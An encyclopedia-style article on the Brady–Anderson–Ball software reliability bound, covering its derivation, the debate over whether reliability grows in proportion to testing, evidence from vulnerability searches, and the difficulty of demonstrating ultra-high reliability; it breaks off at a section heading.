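# The Brady–Anderson–Ball bound: how reliable testing can make software

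## The 1999 paper and its derivation

The Brady–Anderson–Ball bound is a result in software reliability theory that relates the amount of testing a program has had, with a repair after every failure, to how often it will still fail. It is usually summarized as the claim that a large program's mean time to failure grows in proportion to the testing, so a program that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs about 10,000 hours of tests. This summary combines two claims. The first is an inequality that holds for any mix of bugs and sets a minimum for the program's reliability. The second is an approximate equality that holds only if the bugs are distributed in a particular way, and it gave the result its pessimistic reputation.

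Software reliability is the probability that a program works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. According to the National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015), software problems are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same outcome. The chance therefore comes from which inputs the program receives.

Suppose a payroll program processes one employee's record at a time and has two bugs, which are defects that make it fail on some inputs. One bug makes it fail on anyone hired on 29 February, about one person in 1,461, and the other on anyone who holds two posts at the firm, say one in 50. These fractions are the *bug rates*, where a bug rate, ε, is the probability that one random test triggers a given bug. The *failure rate*, E, is the probability that the next test fails, here roughly the sum of the two bug rates, or 0.021. The *mean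 time to failure* (MTTF) is 1/E, about 48 records. Repairing the two-posts bug raises the MTTF to 1,461 records, an increase called *reliability growth*. All these numbers depend on the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the inputs the program receives in use. If the firm ran the program only on people hired in leap-year Februaries, the leap-day bug would have a rate of one in 29.

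### How the paper came about

Robert Brady, whose company sold investment banks a package for tracking their exposure to interest and exchange rates, wrote the paper with Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory and Robin Ball, a physicist at Warwick. They did the work in 1995–6 and presented it on 27 May 1996 at a seminar in Cambridge, during the Isaac Newton Institute's *CCC* programme. The programme ran from January to June 1996 and moved from coding theory through cryptology to security engineering.

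When Brady, Anderson and Ball submitted their paper to a conference, a referee pointed out that Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield had meanwhile published a similar result in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (1996). Presenting what was new properly would have required another paper. The existing one had already been on the web for more than two years, so they issued it unchanged in 1999 as a Cambridge technical report, *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability*.

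In their preface, Brady, Anderson and Ball describe Bishop and Bloomfield's assumptions as less general than their own. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, later credited Bishop and Bloomfield with the first theoretical model and described the Cambridge paper as a tightening of it. In his account, Bishop and Bloomfield found the worst case, and Brady, Anderson and Ball showed that the expected case matches it up to a constant factor. This tightening needs an extra premise.

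### The puzzle and the inequality

A bug with rate ε escapes one random test with probability 1 − ε and t tests with probability (1 − ε)^t, or very nearly e^(−εt). The leap-day bug has about one chance in a thousand of surviving 10,000 random records. If a program had only that bug, its expected failure rate would fall exponentially with testing. Yet in large systems, beginning with the IBM mainframe software that Edward Adams studied, investigators found that failure rates fell far more slowly, roughly as k/t for some constant k. The puzzle is how the exponentials for many separate bugs can add up to such a slow decline.

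In Anderson's illustration, after about ten minutes testers might find a bug with a mean time to failure (MTTF) of ten minutes, and after half an hour they might get lucky and find one with an MTTF of 42 minutes. Testing removes the frequent bugs first, so the remaining bugs become harder to find as testing continues.

Brady and colleagues make this exact as follows. Let N(t) be the expected number of bugs left after t tests, and N0 the number at the start. Every failure leads to a repair, so bugs disappear as fast as tests reveal them:

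dN = −E dt

(A test that triggers two bugs counts as two failures, so early in testing E can exceed one.) Now define S = N + Et. Over a short stretch of testing S changes by dN + E dt + t dE, and the first two terms cancel, which leaves t dE. Repairs only ever lower the failure rate, so dE is negative and S can only fall. At t = 0 it equals N0. Therefore N + Et never exceeds N0, and neither does Et. With k as the largest value that Et reaches,

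E ≤ k/t, where k < N0.

The failure rate has been falling since the first test, so it cannot now be higher than its average so far, which is the number of bugs found divided by the number of tests.

Bishop and Bloomfield's route is shorter, and their constant is better. As Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, restate it, a bug can cause failures after t tests only if it has survived them, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is εe^(−εt). A bug with a high rate contributes little because it has almost certainly gone. One with a low rate contributes little because it hardly ever fires. The worst rate lies in between: setting the derivative to zero gives ε = 1/t, where the contribution is 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718. No bug can do more harm than that, whatever its rate, and N0 bugs together can do at most N0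 times as much:

E ≤ N0/(et), and so MTTF ≥ et/N0.

In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop showed that the same bound holds when testing is measured in separate tests instead of continuous running time. To use it, an engineer needs the amount of testing and an estimate of N0, but no record of past failures.

The proof assumes that repairing one bug doesn't change the failure rates of the others, that the operational profile stays fixed, and that programmers repair each bug as soon as it causes a failure. If a bug has to fail d times before anyone fixes it, the floor drops by a factor of d. The assumption of a fixed profile is the easiest to violate. When Bishop plotted the floor against field data from a commercial teleswitch, the measured reliability dropped suddenly after about a tenth of a year of use. He suggests this may have been because the product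 had moved from field trials to full service.

The bound also applies to an average over many possible test histories. For a single bug with the worst-case failure rate of 1/t, Bishop and Bloomfield calculate a 37% chance that it is still there after t tests, causing failures at that same rate, and a 63% chance that it is gone and the failure rate is zero. With many bugs, this variation largely averages out.

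Both derivations give an upper bound on the failure rate, and therefore a lower bound on the MTTF. After t tests the program is, on average, at least as reliable as this bound, and it may be far more reliable.

### From the inequality to k/t

To explain the slow growth that investigators had observed, Brady and colleagues need E to stay close to k/t over a long stretch of testing, which is a stronger condition than E ≤ k/t. They write Et as k − g(t) and consider the forms the shortfall g might take. g cannot grow as a power of t, because it can never exceed k. If g shrinks like 1/t, it soon accounts for less than one bug, and they ignore it. If g changes very slowly, they treat it as a constant and absorb it into k. They conclude that E ≈ k/t while the number of tests is much larger than the number of original bugs and much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

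This survey of cases considers only powers of t, and it leaves out programs that do not behave that way. If all the bugs had the same rate, for instance, Et would rise to a peak and then collapse exponentially. So the approximate equality is really a statement about how the bugs are distributed, and the paper identifies the distribution it needs. Suppose that the number of bugs with rates between ε and ε + dε is (k/ε)dε. Each contributes εe^(−εt) to the failure rate, the two factors of ε cancel, and the total is the integral of ke^(−εt) over all rates, which is exactly k/t. (The factor of ε in front of the exponential matters. Anderson's later retelling prints the sum without it, and that sum gives the number of bugs left instead of the failure rate.)

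A density of k/ε means that the bugs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. As many bugs have rates between one in a thousand and one in a hundred as between one in a million and one in 100,000, and k is the number of bugs in each interval where the rate grows by a factor of e.

A program with 1,000 bugs spread in this way over rates from 10^−10 to 1 has 100 bugs in each factor of ten. The range covers about 23 factors of e, so k is about 1,000/23, or 43.

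| Tests so far | Bugs left | MTTF (tests) | Guaranteed floor (tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 575 | 230 | 27 |
| 100,000 | 475 | 2,300 | 270 |
| 1 million | 375 | 23,000 | 2,700 |
| 10 million | 275 | 230,000 | 27,000 |
| 100 million | 175 | 2.3 million | 270,000 |

Each tenfold increase in testing finds about 100 more bugs and multiplies the MTTF by ten. The first 10,000 tests find 425 bugs, but between one million and ten million tests, it takes an average of 90,000 tests to find each bug. The floor in the last column comes from the inequality and would hold for any 1,000 bugs, while the MTTF column applies only to these 1,000. The MTTF is about 8.5 times the floor because most of the bugs have rates far from the worst-case rate.

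In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield give a reason to expect the rates at which bugs cause failures to be spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. A bug's rate depends largely on how often its code runs, which depends on a chain of branches, each taken with some probability. Multiplying many such probabilities produces rates that differ by orders of magnitude. In the figures they quote for IBM and Stratus operating systems, one standard deviation in these rates corresponds to a factor of between 13 and 33.

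Their distribution is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, though, rather than a flat band, so k/t would be a fair approximation near the middle of the range but a poor one towards the ends. Knowing the width of the curve also raises the guaranteed floor, from 2.7t/N0 to 7.5t/N0 for a typical large system, where the natural logarithm of the bug rate has a standard deviation of 3.

### Temperature, Murphy's law and evolution

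Brady, Anderson and Ball derived their result using statistical mechanics. With T defined as 1/t, a bug's chance of survival becomes e^(−ε/T). This has the form of the Boltzmann factor, which gives the relative probability of a state with energy ε at temperature T. The bug rate corresponds to energy, and more testing lowers the temperature. After a million tests the temperature is one in a million. Most bugs with rates well above that have been removed, while most with rates well below it remain. The quantity S in the derivation corresponds to entropy.

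Brady and colleagues extend the analogy by defining a "free energy", F, which depends on every bug's probability of survival. They show that F is smallest when each bug survives with probability e^(−εt), and that its value there is −N/t. They conclude that testing removes the fewest bugs consistent with the tests that the program has passed, which they call a version of Murphy's law. This conclusion hardly needs the thermodynamics, because programmers repair what fails, so a bug that no test has triggered stays in the program.

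Murphy's law in this sense concerns the number of bugs, not the rate of failures. The 375 bugs left in the example after a million tests together cause only one failure in 23,000 tests, as long as the inputs come from the same distribution. The danger is that if the software is used differently, customers can encounter daily a bug that was very rare in testing.

Natural selection acts on a species much as testing acts on software. Predators and disease remove the genes that are harmful in the present environment and leave the rest. Anderson's textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance* gives the example of a rabbit population preyed on by snakes. The snakes select for alertness but leave the variation in running speed unchanged. When foxes arrive, that variation lets the average speed rise quickly. The remaining variation helps the rabbits, but its counterpart in software is a stock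 of latent bugs.

The 1999 paper supports the parallel with an experiment by Richard Lenski and Michael Travisano, who followed populations of the bacterium *E. coli* for 10,000 generations after a change of environment. Mean fitness approached its limit along a curve whose distance from that limit shrinks as k/t in the long run. This is weak support because each population grew from a single cell, so selection had almost no existing variation to act on and must have worked largely on new favourable mutations, which the paper's equation leaves out.

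### What follows for software development

The practical corollaries use E ≈ k/t, and so they inherit its premise about the spread of bug rates.

New code accounts for most of the failure rate. If a program consists of components, each with its own constant k and its own history of tests, the program's failure rate is the sum of theirs. If every run uses both an old library with k = 40 and 100 million tests and a new module with k = 4 and 100,000 tests, the library contributes 4 failures in 10 million runs and the module contributes 4 in 100,000. The MTTF of the whole program is about 24,750 runs, and a flawless library would raise it only to 25,000. Reusing well-tested components helps, but the failure rate of the new code limits the gain.

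Rarely run code, such as an error-handling routine, contributes as much to the failure rate as the main loop if both started with the same k. After t tests, a component that runs once in every n tests has had only t/n trials, so it fails with probability kn/t each time it runs. Because it runs only one time in n, it contributes k/t to the failure rate, whatever n is.

Testers also work better in parallel than one after another. Each tester concentrates on some part of the program, according to habit and knowledge, so the failure rate they see is a poor guide to the rest. Brady and colleagues report from their own experience that a debugging team quickly reaches the point of diminishing returns, and that a second tester who takes over the "tested" program often soon finds important bugs. This happens because the number of bugs found in one part grows only with the logarithm of the number of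 tests. Suppose a tester's part of the program has k = 10, with bug rates spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one downwards. Going from 10,000 tests to 20,000 will turn up about seven more bugs, while a colleague who runs those 10,000 extra tests on an untouched part of the same quality will find nearly a hundred.

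## Does reliability really grow only in proportion to testing?

The 1999 paper makes two different claims about how reliable a large program becomes. In the preface, Brady and colleagues describe a lower limit that programs often do not exceed, calling reliability growth "often as poor as can possibly be". Later they describe an upper limit. For a program tested for 10,000 hours, they call an MTTF of about 10,000 hours "the best mean time to failure that we can expect", and add that the real figure will usually be lower.

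The inequality E ≤ k/t gives only a lower bound on the MTTF, t/k. Concluding that the MTTF cannot exceed the test time requires two further conditions. Et has to stay near k, because if it falls, the MTTF rises above t/k. And k has to be at least 1, because otherwise t/k is longer than the test time. The paper's only remark on the size of k is that large systems are very difficult to debug, which suggests that k is not trivial.

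The ceiling is false for very small programs. The Bishop–Bloomfield floor is et/N0, so a program that starts with two bugs has an MTTF of at least 1.36 times its test time, and a program that starts with one bug has at least 2.7 times. But the claim concerns large programs, where k may well be in the tens, which would make the MTTF a small fraction of the test time.

Anderson says the worst case is also the expected one. "Expected" here must refer to what a typical large program does, which depends on the bug rates that typical programs have. It can't refer to the average over possible test histories, because the worst-case bound already applies to that average.

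### The spread of bug rates

Suppose a program has 1,000 bugs, each with a rate of 0.01. Its MTTF is about 2,300 tests after 1,000 tests and about 54 million after 2,000. After 5,000 tests, the chance that even one bug is left is below one in a billion billion. Et peaks at about 368 after the first hundred tests, and E ≈ k/t with k = 368 would give an MTTF of only 14 tests after 5,000 tests. The approximate equality therefore fails badly for this program, although the inequality holds throughout.

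The argument for the approximate equality fails where Brady and colleagues absorb a slowly changing shortfall, g = k − Et, into k. In this program, once the bugs have gone, Et is practically zero, so g is practically equal to k. Absorbing g then leaves a new constant of zero, and the law becomes E ≈ 0, which is true but doesn't show that reliability grows slowly. Only the distribution of bug rates, not the algebra, can keep the new constant above zero.

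The effect of the distribution is easy to work out when the density of bugs is proportional to ε^(−a), where a larger a means that more of the bugs are rare. The failure rate is then proportional to the integral of ε^(1−a)e^(−εt) over all rates. Substituting x = εt takes a factor of t^(a−2) outside the integral, so

MTTF ∝ t^(2−a), for a below 2.

Growth is proportional to testing only at a = 1. For three programs that each start with 1,000 bugs, with rates between 10^−10 and 1, the rule gives these figures:

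| Density of bugs | MTTF grows as | After 10,000 tests | After 1 million | After 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε^(−0.5) | t^1.5 | 2,300 | 2.3 million | 2.3 billion |
| ε^(−1) | t | 230 | 23,000 | 2.3 million |
| ε^(−1.5) | √t | 11,000 | 110,000 | 1.3 million |
| Guaranteed floor for any 1,000 bugs | t | 27 | 2,700 | 270,000 |

The √t program's MTTF grows more slowly than the number of tests. This is consistent with the bound because most of the program's bugs are so rare that its MTTF starts far above the floor. After 10,000 tests the MTTF is about 400 times the floor, and after 100 million it is less than five times the floor. So the inequality limits how low the MTTF can be, but it allows the MTTF to grow less than proportionally over a long stretch of testing.

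The bell curve Bishop and Bloomfield propose, a log-normal distribution, has no single value of a. Differentiating it gives a = 1 + ln(ε/m)/σ², where m is the median bug rate and σ is the standard deviation of its logarithm. With σ = 3, a is 1.5 at about 90 times the median rate, 1 at the median and less than 1 below it. The reliability of a program with such bugs should grow more slowly than the number of tests at first, roughly in proportion when that number is around 1/m, and faster after that, so k/t would describe only the middle stage.

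Bishop and Bloomfield checked their model on a European Space Agency program of about 10,000 lines that computes settings for an antenna array. They measured how often each block of code ran, switched on 28 known bugs and recorded how often each caused a failure. The failure rates were close to the model's prediction. But the fit was worst in the tails, and 28 bugs provide little evidence about the ones that cause failures most rarely, which determine how reliability grows late in testing.

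### Failure records

Edward Adams's study of IBM's mainframe software (1984) is the main evidence for k/t. Adams wanted to know when it is worth installing fixes before a bug has caused trouble, and concluded that most of the benefit comes from removing a few high-rate bugs early. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that about a third of the bugs each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. In a program with 1,000 bugs that followed this pattern, that third would together cause about one failure every 15 years.

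Brady and colleagues find in Adams's tables a density that follows ε^(−1.5) at higher bug rates and ε^(−1) at lower ones. By the rule above, the MTTF should grow as the square root of testing at first and in proportion to it later. This reading depends on their claim that the tables list ε times the density, whereas Adams took them to list the density itself. If Adams was right, the density follows ε^(−0.5) at higher rates and is constant at lower ones, so the MTTF grows first as t^1.5 and then as t². The correction is reasonable if Adams sorted the bugs into classes whose rates rise by equal ratios, because the width of each class is then proportional to ε, which makes its count proportional to ε times the density.

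A log-normal distribution would also produce a crossover from 1.5 to 1 as failure rates fall to its median. Robert Mullen, whose work Bishop and Bloomfield cite, found that a log-normal fitted Adams's data better than the power law Adams had used. The two accounts differ at still lower rates, where the log-normal exponent keeps falling and reliability grows faster. Bugs that rare take thousands of years of running to measure, so the evidence is weakest at the rates where the ceiling most depends on it.

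Littlewood and Strigini give a record from a single program, a command and control system under test. After every tenth failure from the 40th to the 130th, they used a reliability growth model to estimate the MTTF from the failures so far. Four of their ten rows show the trend:

| Failures so far | Test time | Estimated MTTF | Test time ÷ MTTF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 | 42 |
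| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

The last column is Et, which should be constant under the law E ≈ k/t but more than triples. Test time rose by a factor of 11.7 and the MTTF by only 3.65, so the MTTF grew roughly as the square root of test time (the exponent is 0.53), and doubling the MTTF took nearly four times as much testing. This matches the ε^(−1.5) end of Adams's data. The exponent was about 0.45 up to the 80th failure and about 0.60 afterwards, and it should rise like this if the density flattens towards lower rates.

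These MTTFs are a model's estimates for one program, but Littlewood and Strigini report consistently seeing diminishing returns in their own work. With an MTTF of 1,054 after 74,364 units of testing, the guaranteed floor, MTTF ≥ et/N0, implies that N0 is at least about 190. If the estimates are right and every failure led to a successful repair, about 60 bugs were still in the program.

Bishop's data from a commercial teleswitch are evidence only about the floor. To draw it, he set N0 50% higher than the number of bugs detected in the field, which nobody knows in advance. He also drew growth curves for a nuclear reactor trip program with 12 known bugs, and the failure rate always stayed below the bound. This was guaranteed, because he measured each bug's rate separately and calculated the curves from the sum of εe^(−εt), which obeys the bound by algebra.

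### Searching for vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit, and people search for vulnerabilities on a scale that few other kinds of testing reach. One common method is fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of partly random inputs until something crashes. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that each new vulnerability requires exponentially more machines, while finding the same vulnerabilities in half the time requires only twice as many.

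This is close to what we would see if bugs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, because each doubling of testing would then find the same number of new bugs. In a set of 25 programs with one known vulnerability each, the number found rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of machines, and a straight line accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

The result is weaker support for the law than it looks. Each of the 25 vulnerabilities was in a different program, so their rates show how bugs vary between programs, not within one. One was found within 20 seconds on a single machine in every run, and two were never found. Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by dividing the recorded times, which covers a range of 32- to 256-fold in the vulnerability experiments. In three of six programs tested with one of the fuzzers, growth was slower than logarithmic, because exponentially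 more machines didn't produce even a linear increase in the number of inputs that reached new behaviour.

Records of reported vulnerabilities cover much longer periods. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years, which would mean that finding and fixing them hardly improves it. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, responded in 2006 by studying OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years back to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already in the code when that period began in May 1998. Reports of these older vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

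Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability growth models, and only John Musa's logarithmic model, in which the failure rate eventually falls as k/t, passed their tests of fit and prediction. Its estimate of the reporting rate fell from 0.051 a day to 0.024 over the study, which matches k/t if the code had already been searched equally intensely for about 6.7 years beforehand. But this calculation uses calendar time, and vulnerability reports don't record how many people were looking or how skilled they were. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) analysed a decade of vulnerabilities and concluded that factors outside the software affect the rate of discovery much more than its quality does. A falling rate of reports may therefore be partly due to people losing interest in searching the code.

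Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. In both, the number of known vulnerabilities per line of code fell over time, but newly written code showed no steady improvement. Some of the fall is an artefact, since people have had less time to find vulnerabilities in recent releases. The finding about new code is more robust and agrees with the corollary that new code dominates the failure rate.

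### Open and closed source

Anderson used k/t to argue that publishing a program's source code helps attackers and defenders equally. Suppose bugs are λ times harder to find without the source (he cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature systems), and take k = 40, λ = 4 and a million tests. If the source is open, an attacker finds a vulnerability about 40 times in a million attempts. If it is closed, the million tests find only as much as 250,000 would with the source, which leaves a failure rate of 160 per million for anyone who can read the code. But the attacker can't read it either, so he finds vulnerabilities at a quarter of that rate, again about 40 per million.

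The cancellation depends on a = 1. With a density of ε^(−a), closing the source multiplies the attacker's rate of success by λ^(1−a). At λ = 4, closed source halves that rate if a = 1.5 and doubles it if a = 0.5. The square-root growth in Littlewood and Strigini's table would therefore favour closed source, while a log-normal distribution would favour open source late in a program's life. The guaranteed floor stays the same for any distribution, because a bug contributes at most 1/(et) however hard it is to find.

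Anderson says the equivalence holds only in an ideal world, where bugs are numerous and independent, testers find them at random and programmers fix them immediately. He gives many ways real systems differ from this. According to Adams, IBM fixed a mainframe bug the eighth time customers reported it. Open projects may attract better programmers, which lowers k, or users who report problems more effectively, which raises t. When Anderson wrote, Windows and GNU/Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so it should have been that much more reliable if only the amount of testing mattered.

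Attackers can also benefit when a system has many rare bugs. In Anderson's extreme case, a system has a million bugs, each with an MTTF of a billion hours. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who spends a million hours finds about 1,000 of them, so the chance that the defender has already fixed the attacker's bug is about one in a thousand.

Bugs may also be related to one another. Banks had used special cryptographic processors to protect cash machine PINs for some 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had taken any interest in them. Ordinary use had tested the processors thoroughly with honest customers' inputs but hardly at all against hostile experts. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

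AI tools that read source code in search of vulnerabilities are also a new kind of tester. A bug's rate depends on who is testing, and a bug that ordinary inputs trigger once in ten million runs may be obvious to a tool that reads the line containing it. The earlier program with 1,000 evenly spread bugs has 375 left after a million tests, and an MTTF of 23,000 tests. If an AI tool finds half of those 375 bugs, regardless of how often they cause failures, fixing them removes about 188 bugs but only doubles the MTTF in ordinary use, to 46,000. Another million ordinary tests would also double the MTTF, by finding about 30 bugs.

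The k/t law predicts that well-tested code still contains many bugs, each of which the earlier testers would rarely have met. Finding a large number of old bugs in such code therefore doesn't refute the law or show that the earlier testing was careless. It also doesn't show that ordinary users will see a great improvement. The change may be much larger for security, because attackers can run the same bug-finding tool, and their chance of success then depends on the unfixed bugs it can find.

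## Reaching a reliability and demonstrating it

A program can be much more reliable than its testers can show. The earlier program whose 1,000 bugs all have a rate of 0.01 is almost certainly free of them after 5,000 tests. Testers who don't know the bug rates see only that the last failure came after about 750 tests and that the next 4,250 tests passed. That is little evidence that the program will run for billions of tests without failing.

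The k/t law describes how reliable a program becomes through testing and repair, but not how much testing it takes to demonstrate that reliability. Brady and colleagues treat the two as one question. For their 10,000-hour rule they cite Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), which deals mainly with demonstrating reliability.

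### A million years of testing

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA's Langley Research Center, began with a typical flight-control requirement, a failure probability of 10^−9 for a 10-hour flight. At a constant failure rate, this means an MTTF of 10^10 hours. One copy of such a program would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed, and even 10,000 copies running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure. A single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate, so a trustworthy estimate would take even longer.

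The number of inputs matters more than the number of hours. A flight control program processes ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't test it much faster than real time. If a program received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the same requirement would take only 1.3 years to test. Testing is therefore more promising for emergency systems that rarely have to act, such as those that shut down a nuclear reactor.

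Butler and Finelli then asked whether testers could save time by repairing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. They used records of six programs from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In program A1, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six successive versions. A straight line fitted to the logarithms implies that each bug's failure rate is about a quarter (e^(−1.415)) of the previous bug's. At ten inputs a second, the flight requirement becomes a failure rate of 2.78 × 10^−15 per input, and on the fitted line testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet it. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years on average.

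The k/t law gives a similar answer, although neither paper makes the comparison. Bugs whose rates fall by a constant ratio are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, as in the k/ε density. Here the natural logarithm of the rate falls by 1.415 from one bug to the next, so k is 1/1.415, or about 0.7. Setting 0.7/t equal to 2.78 × 10^−15 gives about 2.5 × 10^14 tests, which would take about 8 × 10^5 years at a tenth of a second each. This is more than twice Butler and Finelli's figure, because it covers the search for all the bugs and allows for the chance that the last ones survive longer than average.

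A straight line on a logarithmic scale already assumes that the bugs are evenly spread, so the agreement is not independent evidence for the law. Butler and Finelli fitted the line to six points and extended it over 11 orders of magnitude. If A1 had only ten bugs, with rates on the same line, testers could expect to find the last one within about two days, and the program would then never fail. They would still need over a million years to show by testing alone that it met the requirement.

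### Programs that vote

Engineers build very reliable hardware from less reliable parts by duplicating them, and they can try the same with software. Separate teams write versions of a program from one specification, and the system takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and they fail independently, the chance that two or more fail on the same run is about 3 × 10^−12. A system that runs once a second would then fail with a probability of about 10^−8 per hour, and testers would only have to measure each version's one-in-a-million failure rate.

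Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the same three versions could give a failure probability anywhere between zero and about one in 100 per hour. The system fails whenever two versions fail together, so it fails at least as often as any one pair does. Unless testers have another argument, they must show that each pair meets the system's target, which takes as much testing as showing that a single program meets it.

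John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, and joint failures were so much more common than independence predicts that Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so another version is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams that wrote them never spoke to each other.

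Voting may still help. Using Knight and Leveson's data, Les Hatton calculated that three voting versions were on average five to nine times as reliable as one (reported in Daniels and Tudor, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, 2022). But an experiment can detect dependence only if joint failures are frequent enough to observe. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Anyone who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate about 300-fold.

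### What a run without failures shows

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should conclude from a test in which nothing fails. Suppose that a program fails at an unknown constant rate λ and has run for a time t0 without failing. The probability of such a run is e^(−λt0). An observer with no prior knowledge, who began by treating every value of λ as equally plausible, should now weight each value in proportion to this probability. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are t0e^(−λt0). Multiplying them by e^(−λt), the chance of surviving a further time t, and integrating over all rates gives

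P(no failure for a further t) = t0/(t0 + t).

The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. After 1,000 hours without a failure, its chance of lasting another million is about one in 1,000. For a 10-hour flight, the formula gives a failure probability of 10^−9 only after 10^10 failure-free hours, which equals Butler and Finelli's mean time to failure. Littlewood and Strigini concede that the flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, is rather unrealistic. But they argue that changing how ignorance is represented can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

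Classical statistics gives much the same result. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give the rule in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that 95% confidence in a failure rate below 10^−x per hour requires 3 × 10^x hours without a failure, and 99% confidence requires 4.6 × 10^x.

The number of tests needed to demonstrate a reliability doesn't depend on how many bugs the program had. If k = 43, reaching an MTTF of a million tests takes about 43 million tests, and showing it with 95% confidence takes three million without a failure. A program that never had any bugs needs no testing to reach that MTTF but still needs the same three million tests to show it. A program that only just meets the target will pass this demonstration one time in 20, so in practice a program has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass.

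The alternative is to start with a strong prior belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to conclude from 1,000 failure-free hours that the program has an even chance of lasting a million more. One prior that allows this conclusion gives the program, before any testing, a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours. The test raises it to 50%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

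Even a developer's perfect record gives limited support for such a belief. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, an observer with no other knowledge should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so ten successes out of ten still leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure. Each past product would also have to have been shown to be ultra-reliable to count as a success, and developers have seldom shown this. Mathematical proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini expected that combining all this evidence would support claims of only slightly higher reliability.

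### Partial beliefs and possible perfection

Later researchers have tried to work out how much prior belief a claim needs. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as the probability that the failure rate lies in a certain range. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes the method as taking the least favourable result across all prior distributions that fit those beliefs.

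In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how many demands an assessor must see handled without a failure to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46. With a flat prior, the assessor needs 4,602. An assessor who commits only to the probabilities that the same prior gives to three ranges needs 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the detail of the flat prior within those ranges. Salako and Muhammad still regard ultra-high reliability as often infeasible to demonstrate, and say that any such demonstration would depend strongly on the assessor's partial beliefs. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, also warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case,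 produce dangerously optimistic claims.

Belief that a program has no bugs is more useful for long-run claims. If an assessor can justify a 90% chance of this, the program has at least a 90% chance of never failing, whereas t0/(t0 + t) shrinks towards zero as t grows. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, that good development practice is evidence about whether bugs remain, since it aims to prevent and remove them. It gives little direct evidence of how often the program fails.

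In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2011) apply the idea to systems in which either of two channels can bring the system to a safe state. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station's main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, while the backup is hard-wired and much simpler. Let pA be the probability that the main channel fails on a given demand, and pB the probability that the backup is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. The probability that the system fails on a given demand is then at most pA × pB, even if an imperfect backup would fail every time the main channel did.

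Multiplying the probabilities is valid here, although it wasn't for the voting programs, because the backup is either perfect or imperfect for all demands. A hard demand makes the main channel more likely to fail, but it doesn't affect whether the backup has a bug.

An assessor's doubts about the two channels may be linked, for example if both teams worked from the same mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for common causes, which makes the bound C + (1 − C) × pA × pB. With C = 10^−5, pA = 10^−3 and pB = 10^−2, the bound is about 2 × 10^−5. Lowering both pA and pB to 10^−4 reduces it only to about 10^−5, because nearly all of it then comes from C. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that assessors have no experience of putting numbers on imperfection.

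### Nuclear and aviation practice

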